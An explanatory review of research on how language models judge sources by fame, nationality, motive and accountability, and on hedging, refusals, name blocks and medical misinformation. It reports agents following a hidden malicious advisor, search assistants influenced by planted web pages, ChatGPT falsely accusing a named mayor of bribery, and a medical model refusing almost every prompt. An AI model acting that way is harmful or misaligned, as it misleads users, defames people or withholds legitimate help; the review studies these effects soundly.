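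The difference between an unknown person and a less prominent university is below 0.1 points in every model. Fame matters much more in three of the models. Gemma, for example, rates a text about 0.35 points higher under a leading economist's name than under an unknown one. If the same held for factual claims, an experiment that compared a famous agency with an unknown person could mostly measure fame.

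Crediting a paper to a leading male economist raised GPT-4o mini's rating by 0.39 points. Journal quality made a similar difference. The model rated papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th about 0.30 points lower than papers from the top 25, even though the copies didn't say where they had appeared.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe the effect of unknown names as indistinguishable from zero. That description fits their results for Gemma and Llama, but they also found small, statistically significant gains for GPT-4o mini and a small loss for Claude when the unknown name was a woman's.

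The comparison between persons and universities has two other problems. A model that recognises a leading economist's name has probably learned where that economist works, so the name may also imply an elite university. The universities appear only as the employers of unnamed authors, so even in the institutional versions, a person makes the claim.

The first version combines names and universities in one prompt, so it can test whether a famous name raises ratings less when an elite university is also listed. But with real people, most of the combinations are false. If a model has learned that an economist works at Harvard, it may give a lower rating when the same name appears with a Thai university because the name and affiliation don't match.

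Human reviewers can respond far more strongly to a famous name. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), which Pataranutaporn and colleagues discuss, Huber and colleagues invited reviewers to assess a finance manuscript by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Rejection was recommended by 22.6 percent of reviewers when the manuscript carried the laureate's name, 48.2 percent when it was anonymous, and 65.4 percent when it carried only the unknown author's name. The unknown name hurt the manuscript with these reviewers, but unknown names made little difference to most of the models. The two experiments aren't directly comparable because the models rated papers already published in journals.

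### The same statement from different countries

Nationality can have a larger effect than any of these names. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics, including lockdowns, healthcare and the war in Ukraine. Each model (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. Some conditions attributed the statement to "a person" or to a person from China, France or the United States. Others attributed it to a language model, and one gave no author.

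When no author was given for the statements, average agreement was usually above 90 percent. Attributing them to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. The largest drop across all topics was 6.2 percentage points, in DeepSeek Reasoner, which a Chinese company developed.

On international politics, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. The researchers saw no such effect on environmental topics. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a person from China.

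The individual examples suggest that a lower opinion of Chinese sources doesn't fully explain this. DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty a score of 85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to a person from China. Its stated reason was that someone from China would be expected to support the Chinese government's position. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of public healthcare fell from 95 to 0 when the statement was attributed to a person from the United States, because the proposal didn't match the American system.

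In these cases, the models seem to have judged whether the statement suited its author instead of whether they agreed with it. Germani and Spitale think the models adopt the viewpoint they expect from someone of that nationality. The models' explanations support this, although a model's account of its own answer can be wrong. If Germani and Spitale are right, a low score is poor evidence of distrust. A careful reader might even give more weight to someone who contradicts their own government, since that person has less reason to do so unless they mean it.

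Calling the author "a person" without a nationality changed agreement only slightly, lowering it in three models and raising it by 0.67 points in o3-mini. This fits the results with unknown economists, where adding a human source had little effect unless the name gave further information. However, none of these descriptions, including "a person from China", identified a specific individual.

The effect of a person's country also depends on what the person is doing. In AlDahoul and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from poorer countries who requested access to papers and data. Two small open-weight models favoured requesters from the Global North regardless of national income. A model could therefore favour a requester from a poor country but still rate the same person's paper lower because of that country.

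### What a real name brings with it

Real names make an experiment more realistic. Users ask about articles from the BBC and papers from Harvard, and a test with invented outlets can't measure how models treat those names. A real source also has a record of accuracy, so a researcher could check whether a model's preference matches that record, though none of these experiments does.

But a real name changes many things at once. The names of leading female economists raised ratings less than those of leading male economists in all four models that Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested. The models could be biased against women, or the five women in the experiment could be less famous than the five men. Invented names avoid this problem because an experimenter can change the suggested gender without also changing the reputation.

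How often a name appears in training text is harder to control. Khan and colleagues searched ten large text collections for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few and ranked high. So how often an outlet appears with that phrase doesn't by itself explain the ranking. However, the search didn't distinguish praise from criticism, and an outlet may often appear with the phrase because people accuse it of having no standards.

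Later stages of training also affect which sources a model prefers. Khan and colleagues compared two models built from the same version of Llama, one trained to follow instructions in the usual way and the other trained on reasoning produced by DeepSeek-R1. The models' source preferences differed markedly, although both had started with the same associations from the original training text.

Using real names also limits which people an experiment can include. A model's training data probably covers a Nobel laureate or a leading economist, but not the engineer who signed last year's inspection of a local bridge. For most people who are accountable for their claims, a real name carries no more information than an invented one. Any reason to give their claims extra weight has to come from the prompt, for example from a description of the engineer's job, record or liability for mistakes.

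## Experiments on motive, anonymity and accountability

A prompt can mention a source's job or record, and also what the source stands to gain or lose from a claim. Researchers have tested how language models respond to payment and other motives far more than how they respond to identity or penalties.

### Advice and overheard answers

People who give advice may want to influence the listener, but someone whose answer is overheard usually doesn't. Wu and colleagues tested whether models make this distinction, using a game from research on people. Two players each estimate how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contains. The second player's picture is harder but has the same answer. After guessing, the second player sees a number from the first player and may revise the guess. The prompt describes the number either as advice or as an answer the second player secretly saw.

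GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, moved their answers less toward another player's advice than toward that player's secretly observed answer. They also moved less when the players were competing for a reward than when they shared one. But when the models reasoned in writing first, they moved more than 60 percent of the way to the other player's number in three of four cases, while people moved 34 percent of the way for advice and 37 percent for observed answers.

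### Recommendations from paid speakers

In a second experiment, ten models judged recommendations about finance, real estate and medicine. Each speaker had one of four degrees of closeness to the listener, such as stranger or friend, and one of four levels of payment for making the recommendation. For each of the 16 combinations, each model rated how good the recommended option was likely to be. In separate conversations, it rated how much each character could be trusted and how attractive each payment was.

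Wu and colleagues compared these ratings with a mathematical model of a rational listener. It assumes that a speaker weighs the listener's interests against their own:

speaker's total reward = λ × listener's outcome + (1 − λ) × speaker's outcome

The speaker is completely altruistic when λ is 1 and completely selfish when λ is 0. The rational listener infers how good the option would have to be for a speaker with a given λ to recommend it.

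Four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the rational listener and 0.92 to 0.94 with people's judgments. Three small models and three reasoning models did worse. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational listener averaged 0.33. It was 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to the model itself, but −0.14 when the model was helping a user who had received the recommendation. The researchers ran the reasoning models only 10 times per condition, compared with 40 or more for the others, so noise may explain part of the gap.

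These high correlations don't establish that the large models trusted the speakers by the right amount. The researchers calculated the rational listener's answers from each model's own ratings of trust and payment, so a model with badly mistaken ratings could still score well by applying them consistently. Correlation also doesn't measure how much a model discounts a claim. If the rational listener rated three options 90, 50 and 10, a model that rated them 60, 58 and 56 would correlate with it perfectly, even though the payments barely changed the model's ratings.

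Closeness also brings some accountability. A friend who recommends a bad investment may lose the friendship, a risk a stranger doesn't face. The prompts were meant to vary benevolence, but a model that trusted the friend more could have been responding to either benevolence or accountability.

### What a penalty would change

The same equation shows why accountability could matter even when a speaker has a strong interest in being believed. Suppose a broker earns $100 if a client buys an investment. The client gains $50 if the investment is good and loses $80 if it is bad. The broker gives their own and the client's interests equal weight (λ = 0.5) and recommends the investment whenever the total reward is above zero.

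| Investment | Broker's total reward with no fine | Broker's total reward with a $150 fine for recommending a bad investment |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 75 | 75 |
| Bad | 0.5 × (−80) + 0.5 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × (−80) + 0.5 × (−50) = −65 |

Without the fine, the broker recommends both good and bad investments, so the client learns nothing from the recommendation. When recommending a bad investment carries a $50 fine, the broker recommends only good ones. Even a broker who cared nothing for the client would do this to avoid the fine.

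A rational listener should therefore trust this broker much more after learning about the fine, even though the commission hasn't changed. Wu and colleagues varied what speakers could gain but didn't include a penalty for bad recommendations. Adding one would require only small changes to their prompts. They also leave the comparison between individuals and groups to future research.

### Real advertisements

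The large models' judgments reflected motives much less closely in real advertisements. Wu and colleagues removed product names from transcripts of 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos. Three models rated each product's quality, how much the channel gained from the sponsorship, and how trustworthy the channel was. The correlation with the rational listener fell to between −0.01 and 0.19.

The researchers added a sentence asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives. The correlation rose for every combination of model and prompt, but the highest was only 0.31. Correlations tended to be higher for short transcripts than for long ones, which suggests that other material in the transcript distracted the models from the motive.

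The test itself may explain part of the drop. In the earlier experiment, some speakers earned nothing and others earned a lot. Here every channel had a sponsor, so the incentives probably differed less, and correlations are usually lower when there is less variation. The transcripts also described the products. A sensible reader would use those descriptions, but the rational listener does not include them.

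### Advisors with a hidden aim

In the experiments by Robinson and colleagues, the model carried out tasks while receiving suggestions from an advisor whose aim it didn't know. The tasks were to find a safe video game download among websites that spread viruses, choose the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, and select a code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 played the advisor. The researchers gave it the correct solution and told it either to help the model or to steer the model toward a bad choice.

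The six agents included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Without advice, they solved about 71 percent of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91 percent, and malicious advice lowered it to about 31 percent. There were only 24 tasks, four of them involving websites, so the figures for particular models are uncertain. The study compares each agent's results with its own performance without advice and has no human comparison.

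The agents often followed advice that they could recognise as bad. When the researchers asked them to rate the value of following a suggestion on a scale from −1 to 1, the agents gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice an average of 0.54.

The researchers warned the agents that a suggestion could be "either helpful or manipulative" and told them to follow it only if they believed it was right. The warning made the agents more cautious about all advice. Success under malicious advice rose by about 18 percentage points, but success under helpful advice fell by about 16. If half of all advisors were malicious, these averages imply that warned agents would solve about 62 percent of the tasks, compared with 61 percent for unwarned agents and 71 percent for agents that ignored every advisor.

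Robinson and colleagues also built software that judges the advice separately from the agent's own choice. The software queries the model once to extract the recommended action, again to estimate that action's value with the advisor's message hidden, and a third time to choose an action without any advice. It updates its trust in the advisor after each estimate. When a suggestion conflicts with the agent's choice, the software follows the suggestion only if that trust exceeds the agent's estimated ability.

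With this software, agents solved about 67 percent of the tasks under malicious advice and 74 percent under helpful advice. They lost most of the benefit of helpful advice because the software sets initial trust in the advisor to neutral. For an agent with an estimated ability of 0.7, the first suggestion needs a value above about 0.89 to override the agent's choice. Knowing who the advisor was might justify more initial trust, but the prompts described the advisor only as external, with no name, employer or reputation to lose.

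### The motives of whistleblowers

Whistleblowers are often identified people with a lot to lose, and others may suspect them of acting out of spite or for personal advantage. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) studies how five models judge whistleblowers' motives. The models were given a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The physician either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper.

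The models rated the physician as more concerned for others and less hostile than two samples of people did. The average differences were 1.13 and 1.07 points on a six-point scale. The story presents the fraud as a fact, so the ratings don't measure whether the models would accept the physician's report as true. If the models rated someone making an unproven allegation just as favorably, they might accept the allegation more readily than people would, but nobody seems to have tested this.

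Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 4 12B and four recent Claude models. They also asked Gemma to complete a sentence about why an insurance employee had reported colleagues or kept quiet. People mentioned wanting to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3 percent of their answers, depending on the version of the story, while Gemma mentioned this in at most 1 percent. When the researchers added that the employee held a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a motive in 55 to 93 percent of its answers.

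Gemma apparently took the grudge into account when the story mentioned it but seldom inferred one on its own. Models in the advertising experiments similarly did better when an instruction drew attention to the speaker's incentives. A test of accountability might also find an effect when the prompt says a witness could go to prison for lying, but little or none when the model has to infer this from the word "testified".

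Gemma's internal activity could also have represented malice that its ratings did not show. To test this, Wu and Shi used *probes*, simple statistical models that estimate a property of a text from a language model's internal activity. The probe's estimate of hostility did not differ significantly from Gemma's rating, so there was no sign of unreported malice. When the researchers shifted the internal activity in the direction associated with hostile motives, Gemma's ratings of hostility and self-interest rose to the human level, which is evidence that this activity can influence its answers.

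### Trustworthiness inside small models

*Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) used probes to look for signals of how trustworthy a text seems inside Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The inputs were 1,400 first-person accounts of buying and using products. Readers had rated how trustworthy each account seemed, and the writers had reported how they felt about the experience, including how fair it seemed, how certain they had felt about it and how responsible they felt for what happened.

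The best probes distinguished accounts with high trust ratings from those with low ratings 62 to 67 percent of the time. Each figure is the highest among hundreds of probes, so chance probably inflates it slightly. Further training on the trust ratings improved some probes but did not much change where in the models the information appeared.

Yeo and colleagues report that trustworthiness is most strongly associated with fairness, certainty and the writer's accountability. Their main evidence is that probes for these three properties also worked well. This shows that the models' activity contains information about all three, but not that the models use a writer's accountability to judge trustworthiness. The probes' F1 scores also depend on how common a label is. If 80 percent of the accounts were labelled "certain", a probe that always predicted "certain" would score 0.89 out of 1.

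"Accountability" also has a different meaning in this study, where it refers to a customer taking responsibility for what happened with a purchase, as in "I ordered the wrong size, so it was my own fault." Writing this doesn't make the customer answerable for whether the review is true, because an anonymous reviewer who invented the whole story could write the same sentence without risking anything.

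Even a perfect correlation between a model's activity and the content of reviews wouldn't show that the model gives more weight to accountable sources. The reviews differ in tone, detail, subject and how far the writer admits fault, and a probe can pick up any of these. The model might also never use that information when deciding whether to accept a claim. Testing this would require keeping the review the same, changing only what the writer had at stake, and then asking the model a question whose answer depended on the claim.

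### Signatures, oaths and disclosed interests

No known experiment presents the same claim to a model as signed or anonymous, on or off the record, or sworn or unsworn. None gives a model conflicting accounts from a whistleblower and an employer. It is therefore unknown whether accountability makes a model more willing to accept a person's claim, or whether models would still favor institutions over a person with something to lose. The realistic usernames in the study by Schuster and colleagues are a poor substitute for a signature, because such an account could belong to anyone.

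Pradhan and Goley varied whether a source disclosed a conflict of interest. In some versions of their workplace thread about customer retention, the analyst adds, "Same model I built when I sourced them." An analyst who first proposed the investment may want it to go ahead. But the sentence only hints at this motive, and it also suggests experience with the company, which could make the estimate more credible. The researchers average each source's influence over the versions with and without the disclosure, so their figures don't isolate its effect.

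The experiment does show a weakness in how models treat claims that anyone could check. Publishing detailed figures normally exposes an analyst to criticism, which is a reason to trust the analyst more. But when no other source agreed with the analyst, adding impossible statistics to a description of sound methods raised the analyst's influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid statistics did. All six models could identify at least some of the impossible figures when asked to review the claim by itself. A false claim may therefore gain influence by looking open to checking, even though the model hasn't checked it.

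Telling the models to verify the statistics often reduced their trust in valid figures too. Pradhan and Goley conclude that no instruction made the models properly selective, but Claude Opus 4.5 was more selective than that suggests. On their scale from 0 to 1, its reliance on the analyst fell by 0.24 when the statistics were impossible and by only 0.05 when they were valid.

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) varies what a paper's authors say about their use of AI. This disclosure describes how they produced the paper, not who paid them or what they stand to gain.

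A defendant's statement in court is closer to accountable testimony, because the defendant is identified and faces serious consequences. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models played jurors who judged cases with and without a statement from the defendant. About 70 to 80 percent of the judgments were the same either way. Some replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited inconsistencies in the statement as a further reason to find the defendant guilty. Because the whole statement is either present or absent, the comparison measures the combined effect of what the defendant said and who said it. Defendants also have an obvious interest in being acquitted, which could cancel out any extra trust the models gave them for having so much at stake.

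## Refusals and hedging

A model can accept the same claim from an agency and from a person and still write about the two differently. Suppose a text says that the wells in an invented town contain more nitrate than the law allows. In one version the Halvern Water Agency reports this, and in the other a chemist called Dr Reyes does. A user asks whether the wells are over the limit, and the model answers:

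- Yes. The Halvern Water Agency found nitrate above the legal limit in the town's wells.
- Yes, it appears so. Dr Reyes claims that nitrate in the town's wells is above the legal limit, although nobody else seems to have confirmed this.

If the user then asks how likely the wells are to be over the limit, the model might say 90 percent both times. A study that recorded only the yes or only the percentage would find no difference, but the second answer would leave most readers less sure.

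No published study appears to compare how often models hedge or refuse when the same claim comes from an institution and from an individual. According to Jhang, most experiments on sources have recorded which answer a model picks, how often it is right, or a single probability. Schuster and colleagues let models abstain, but only by choosing a fixed option.

### Coding the wording of an answer

To measure hedging, raters need a fixed list of features. A simple scheme for the two answers about the wells would record the following.

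| Feature | Answer about the agency's claim | Answer about Dr Reyes's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting verb | "found" | "claims" |
| Qualifiers | None | "it appears so" |
| Attribution | Kept | Kept, but without her profession |
| Added caveats | None | Nobody else has confirmed the claim |
| Stated confidence | 90 percent | 90 percent |

"Found" implies that the wells are over the limit, while "claims" leaves this open and often suggests doubt. The model's choice of verb is informative only if the prompt used the same neutral verb, such as "reports", for both sources. Otherwise the model may be copying the prompt's wording. The prompts in *Authority Bias in Language Models* would cause this problem in a study of hedging. The weak-source prompt reads "One source suggests the answer might be X", and the strong-source prompt reads "According to the verified source, it is X." A model that hedged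 more after the weak-source prompt could be repeating the doubt in "suggests" and "might".

Attribution needs to be coded in more detail than present or absent. *FactAppeal* (2025), a scheme for annotating news articles, marks whether a factual claim has a source and separately marks details such as the source's title or office. A similar scheme would detect when an answer replaces "Dr Reyes" with "a chemist", so that the reader no longer knows whom to question.

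Attributions also tend to disappear when models condense text. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) tests whether a claim's source and degree of certainty survive when a model compresses its notes. They survived 14.4 percent of the time in prose and 30.3 percent when the notes had separate fields for them. A second run with 60 new claims gave almost the same figures. An assistant could therefore hedge Dr Reyes's claim in one conversation, then state it as fact in the next when working from its notes.

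Caveats can be just as rare. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published their own web pages and checked whether search assistants attached a warning when using them. The assistants attached one to only 26.8 percent of the material they cited or used.

Raters should not see who the source was. The experimenter can replace names, titles and pronouns so that raters read "The source found" and "The source claims". Otherwise, the raters' own trust in agencies could create the difference the study is meant to measure. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which people took verbal expressions of uncertainty to mean a higher probability when the event was common or had severe consequences. A rater who expects agencies to be right might likewise read "probably" as firmer in an answer about an agency. If a language model does the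 rating, the source should be hidden from it too, since it may share the preference under study.

Masking hides the attribution from the raters, so someone else, or a simple program, has to code it from the original answers. Masking can also fail if an answer contains a clue such as "its annual survey". Asking the raters to guess the kind of source would help reveal such leaks, but they might also guess correctly from verbs like "found" and "claims", which are part of the effect.

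### How well hedges track confidence

A model's hedges give some indication of whether it is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system whose answers include a part based on the model's own knowledge. The table shows how often that part was correct, depending on the model's wording.

| Wording | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
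| "not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No such words | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Both models were right more often when they sounded more certain. But Qwen gave no indication of how certain it was in 67 percent of its answers, and Llama gave none in 29 percent. These answers were less accurate than the ones that expressed confidence, so a rater shouldn't score the absence of a hedge as full confidence. Counting hedges would also make Qwen look more confident than Llama, when it may just comment on its certainty less often.

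A hedge such as "probably" can mean different things on different questions. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that a model's accuracy when it used a given expression of confidence shifted significantly when the kind of question changed. A study therefore has to attribute the same claims to both kinds of source. If it compared agencies' claims about water with individuals' claims about crime, a difference in how the model used "probably" could come from the topic rather than the source.

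Percentages leave little room for a difference between the agency and Dr Reyes to show. In research Jhang cites, models' stated confidence mostly fell between 80 and 100 percent, usually on a multiple of five. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made extreme answers less common in all 15 of Jhang's test configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points, but in many of them the estimates then moved less in response to new information.

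### Expressions of certainty in the prompt

In an early study, *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) examined how expressions of certainty in the prompt affected accuracy. They added 50 phrases to trivia questions. A prompt might ask for the capital of France and continue with "I think it's", "I'm certain it's" or "Wikipedia says it's", leaving the model to supply the city. They tested OpenAI models ranging from small versions of GPT-3 to GPT-4.

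Confident phrases made the answers less accurate. The largest of the original GPT-3 models was right 40 percent of the time on average after phrases that expressed certainty and 47 percent after phrases that expressed uncertainty. On one set of questions, accuracy was 42 percent after "I'm certain it's" and 56 percent after a phrase that included "need to double check". Phrases that indicated where the information came from, such as "I heard" or "Wikipedia says", improved accuracy on three of the four question sets. Naming a particular source made no consistent difference.

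Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. "I'm sure" and "it must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "it could be" and "maybe it's" appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. People who knew the answer tended to sound less certain than people who were asking, and the models may have learned to continue each style accordingly. If so, a model's choice between "found" and "claims" may also reflect journalists' habits rather than its estimate of how likely each claim is to be true.

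These results can't show whether models trust Wikipedia. The prompt contains only an unfinished sentence, not a claim by Wikipedia. The researchers measured whether the completed answer was right, not how much the model hedged.

Later experiments put the whole claim in the prompt and ask the model for a probability. In Jhang's experiment, hearsay weakened the effect of new information. In seven of the configurations, it also made the estimate move the wrong way more often. For instance, a sentence that should have raised the estimated probability of a conclusion sometimes lowered it. "Someone said" may therefore work partly as a hint that the information is false. Jhang didn't test named sources, so it is unclear whether "Dr Reyes said" would have a similar effect.

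Jhang also describes a 2025 experiment that comes closer to comparing institutions with individuals. Kim and colleagues measured models' stated confidence after showing them evidence from either a professor's peer-reviewed paper or an anonymous blog post. These sources differ in expertise, review and anonymity at once. The evidence also always supported the correct answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether the professor's name would make a model too confident in a false claim.

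In some languages, speakers can hedge through grammar. Turkish has a verb ending for things the speaker heard about or inferred, and a coding scheme based on English verbs and qualifiers would miss it. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) used such endings to compare people with language models. According to Jhang's summary, the credibility of the source had a stable effect on people but an unstable and often reversed effect on models.

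### How the user's question changes the answer

Whether a model voices a doubt depends partly on whether the question invites one. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small language model, with falsehoods that it could correct. When the prompt asserted that London was the capital of France and then asked for the truth, the model usually corrected the claim. When the prompt asked how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" had, the model tended to leave the error uncorrected. On the same facts, it made 18 errors with the second kind of prompt and between one and four with each of the other kinds.

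The same could happen with the wells. A model asked "Are the wells over the limit?" is being asked to judge the claim. The question "When will the town clean up the wells?" assumes the claim is true, so a model might answer it without hedging, whoever reported the nitrate. An experiment that asked only the second question could find equal treatment because nothing in the question prompted the model to comment on the source.

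Subtler differences in phrasing can also affect answers. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions from law, medicine, finance and simulated robotics, varying the phrasing but not the facts. Models that were accurate on each phrasing separately could still answer inconsistently across phrasings.

*Epistemic Fragility in Large Language Models* (Krastev, Sweatman and colleagues, 2025) examines how the framing of a prompt affects the correction of misinformation. The researchers wrote 320 prompts on ten subjects, collected 2,560 responses from four leading models, and coded how strongly each response corrected the false claim. Corrections were less likely and less effective when the user wanted something creative, claimed an expert role, or framed the request in a closed-minded rather than open-minded way.

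The models also differed a great deal in how often they strongly corrected claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of doing so were 74 percent lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. If Sonnet strongly corrected 80 percent of claims, for example, Gemini would strongly correct about 51 percent. This difference alone doesn't show which sources either model treats as reliable.

Developers can also ask for hedging directly. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) compared reports that LLM research agents wrote with and without extra instructions to match their conclusions to the evidence. One such instruction was to state the conditions under which a finding holds. If a company gave its chatbot similar instructions, the chatbot might add more caveats about every source, so a difference in hedging between two chatbots may come from their system prompts.

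### Privacy and defamation

Refusals are harder to interpret than hedges, because naming a person can trigger rules unrelated to that person's credibility. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits the company's models from providing private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, and neither users nor developers can override this rule. A model should still give out the office phone number of a city's mayor, and OpenAI counts a refusal to do so as a violation, but the model should decline to provide the mayor's personal number.

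The rule protects people but not agencies, so it could make refusals more common only for claims by individuals. If a user asks a model to find out what Dr Reyes has said about the wells and how to reach her, the model might decline because she is a private individual, even if it would have accepted her measurements. A request for the agency's statement and phone number would not raise that concern.

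Under a separate rule, models should summarise, translate or reformat text that the user has pasted in, even if it contains personal details. One of OpenAI's examples is turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. An experiment in which the model summarises a pasted article should therefore produce fewer privacy refusals than one in which it has to look the person up, although OpenAI cautions that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

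Policy can also cause hedging. OpenAI wants to limit errors such as "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person", and lists expressing uncertainty as one way to do so. If Dr Reyes accuses a factory manager of polluting the wells, a model may add "allegedly" to protect the manager. It should then do the same when the agency makes the accusation. OpenAI also asks for a short disclaimer on medical, legal and financial questions, so a doctor's claims about medicine could get more caveats than an agency's claims about bridges just because of the subject.

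The clearest case of a refusal unrelated to credibility dates from late 2024, when users discovered that certain names stopped ChatGPT from answering. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza. 404 Media found that typing one of the names it tested in a prompt produced an error message and ended the chat, whatever the user was asking. OpenAI soon fixed the problem for "David Mayer", but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still caused it and that the company would not explain why.

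Zittrain is a professor at Harvard. An experimenter who attributed a claim to him at that time would have received a refusal in every trial, but would probably have received an answer when attributing the same claim to Harvard. The result would have looked like an extreme preference for the institution.

Complaints about false statements probably explain some of the blocks. ChatGPT falsely said that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. As TechSpot points out, he was a whistleblower. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023, and about a month later a Techdirt reader noticed that a block on his name prevented the chatbot from discussing him.

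The explanation is incomplete, though. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Turley and a radio host, Mark Walters, had also complained of false accusations by ChatGPT, but Walters's name isn't on Techdirt's list. Another report in the database suggests that privacy restrictions may connect the blocked names.

A careful experimenter will probably notice a block that returns an error message, but a polite refusal or an extra "reportedly" is harder to trace to a policy. To check for a policy effect, the experimenter can keep the name in the prompt but give the person another role. If the agency makes the claim about the wells and Dr Reyes only took the photographs, a refusal can't reflect distrust of her as a source. Invented names avoid blocks on specific real people, but the model may still treat an invented chemist as a private individual whose details it should protect.

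### The requester's affiliation

A user's claimed affiliation can also change the answer. In the study by Krastev and colleagues, models corrected misinformation less strongly when the user was presented as an expert. A model might reasonably assume that an expert needs less explanation, but it usually can't check the user's expertise, and the claims it was correcting in this study were false. The study measured only the strength of corrections, so it doesn't show whether the same role makes a model more or less likely to refuse.

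Some differences in how models treat requesters are intentional. OpenAI allows its rules to vary with user characteristics such as age. A teenager and an adult could therefore get different answers about the same source, even if the model treated the source as equally reliable in both cases.

The requester's effect on the model is easy to confuse with the source's effect when the requester works for the source. If a user writes "I work for the Halvern Water Agency" and pastes in the agency's notice, the model may leave out a caveat because the user seems well informed. An experimenter who compared this response with one given to an anonymous user who pasted in Dr Reyes's report would then attribute the effect of the user's job to the agency. The simplest precaution is to give the requester no affiliation in any prompt. To measure the requester's effect, an experimenter could have both an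 agency employee and an unaffiliated user submit each document.

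## Realistic documents and search assistants

In the nitrate example, only the name of the source changes. Outside experiments, an agency's claim usually appears in an official report and a private individual's in an email or forum post, so the wording and level of detail change too. Studies with realistic documents measure how a model responds to all these differences together. They come closer to what users experience but make it harder to tell how much of the response is due to the source.

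### False medical advice in hospital notes and forum posts

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, tested whether models accept false medical advice in three kinds of text. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary for healthcare managers, two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. Physicians also picked 140 health myths from more than 760 forum posts. For the third kind of text, physicians wrote 300 short clinical scenarios, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, which led the study. A *Lancet* commentary, which appears in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, reports that the study used 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while the press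 release mentions nine models and more than a million prompts.

The neutral prompts asked the models to identify any incorrect or fabricated medical information. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted 46.1 percent of the false recommendations in discharge notes but only 8.9 percent of the myths from Reddit. The overall rate was 32 percent, according to Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical claims. That average depends on the mix of texts. If models accepted the false claims in the scenarios about as rarely as those from Reddit, discharge notes must have made up roughly 60 percent of the prompts.

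The gap between notes and posts is in the same direction as the ranking by Schuster and colleagues, in which social media users tied for last. But in the Schuster study, the sources made equally plausible claims in identical tables. Science-Based Medicine says the notes and posts contain the same false claims in different styles. That doesn't match how the claims were selected, since the physicians made up the claims for the notes and took the myths from the forums.

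The claims also differed in how easy they were to reject. Physicians had just invented the advice in the discharge notes, such as that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk, or that a patient should avoid citrus before laboratory tests. Nobody had published corrections of this advice. The claims from social media included one about rectal garlic, which a model could reject no matter who recommended it, and its training data may have included corrections of popular myths.

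In a discharge note, the model also had to find one false recommendation among genuine ones. Length may matter less, because Science-Based Medicine reports that the prompts were about the same length. Clinical language alone probably doesn't explain why models accepted false claims in discharge notes at a high rate, because the physicians' scenarios presumably used it too, and models accepted few of the false claims in those.

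Every text contained a false claim, so the acceptance rates can't distinguish a model's sensitivity to errors from its general willingness to trust a kind of document. A model that found fault with everything would have scored perfectly. Dennstädt points out that one medical model, MediPhi, accepted no false claims only because it refused to answer almost every prompt. If real discharge notes contain far fewer errors than Reddit posts, a model should be more willing to trust them, and it would then miss more of the errors planted in them by an experimenter.

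Even without these problems, the notes would be a poor test of whether models treat institutional and individual claims differently, because a clinician writes a discharge note and a hospital issues it.

### A senior clinician's endorsement

Another part of the experiment changed only how a claim was introduced. When the prompt said that a senior clinician endorsed the recommendation, acceptance rose from 32 to 35 percent. It rose for discharge notes and scenarios but barely changed for social media posts.

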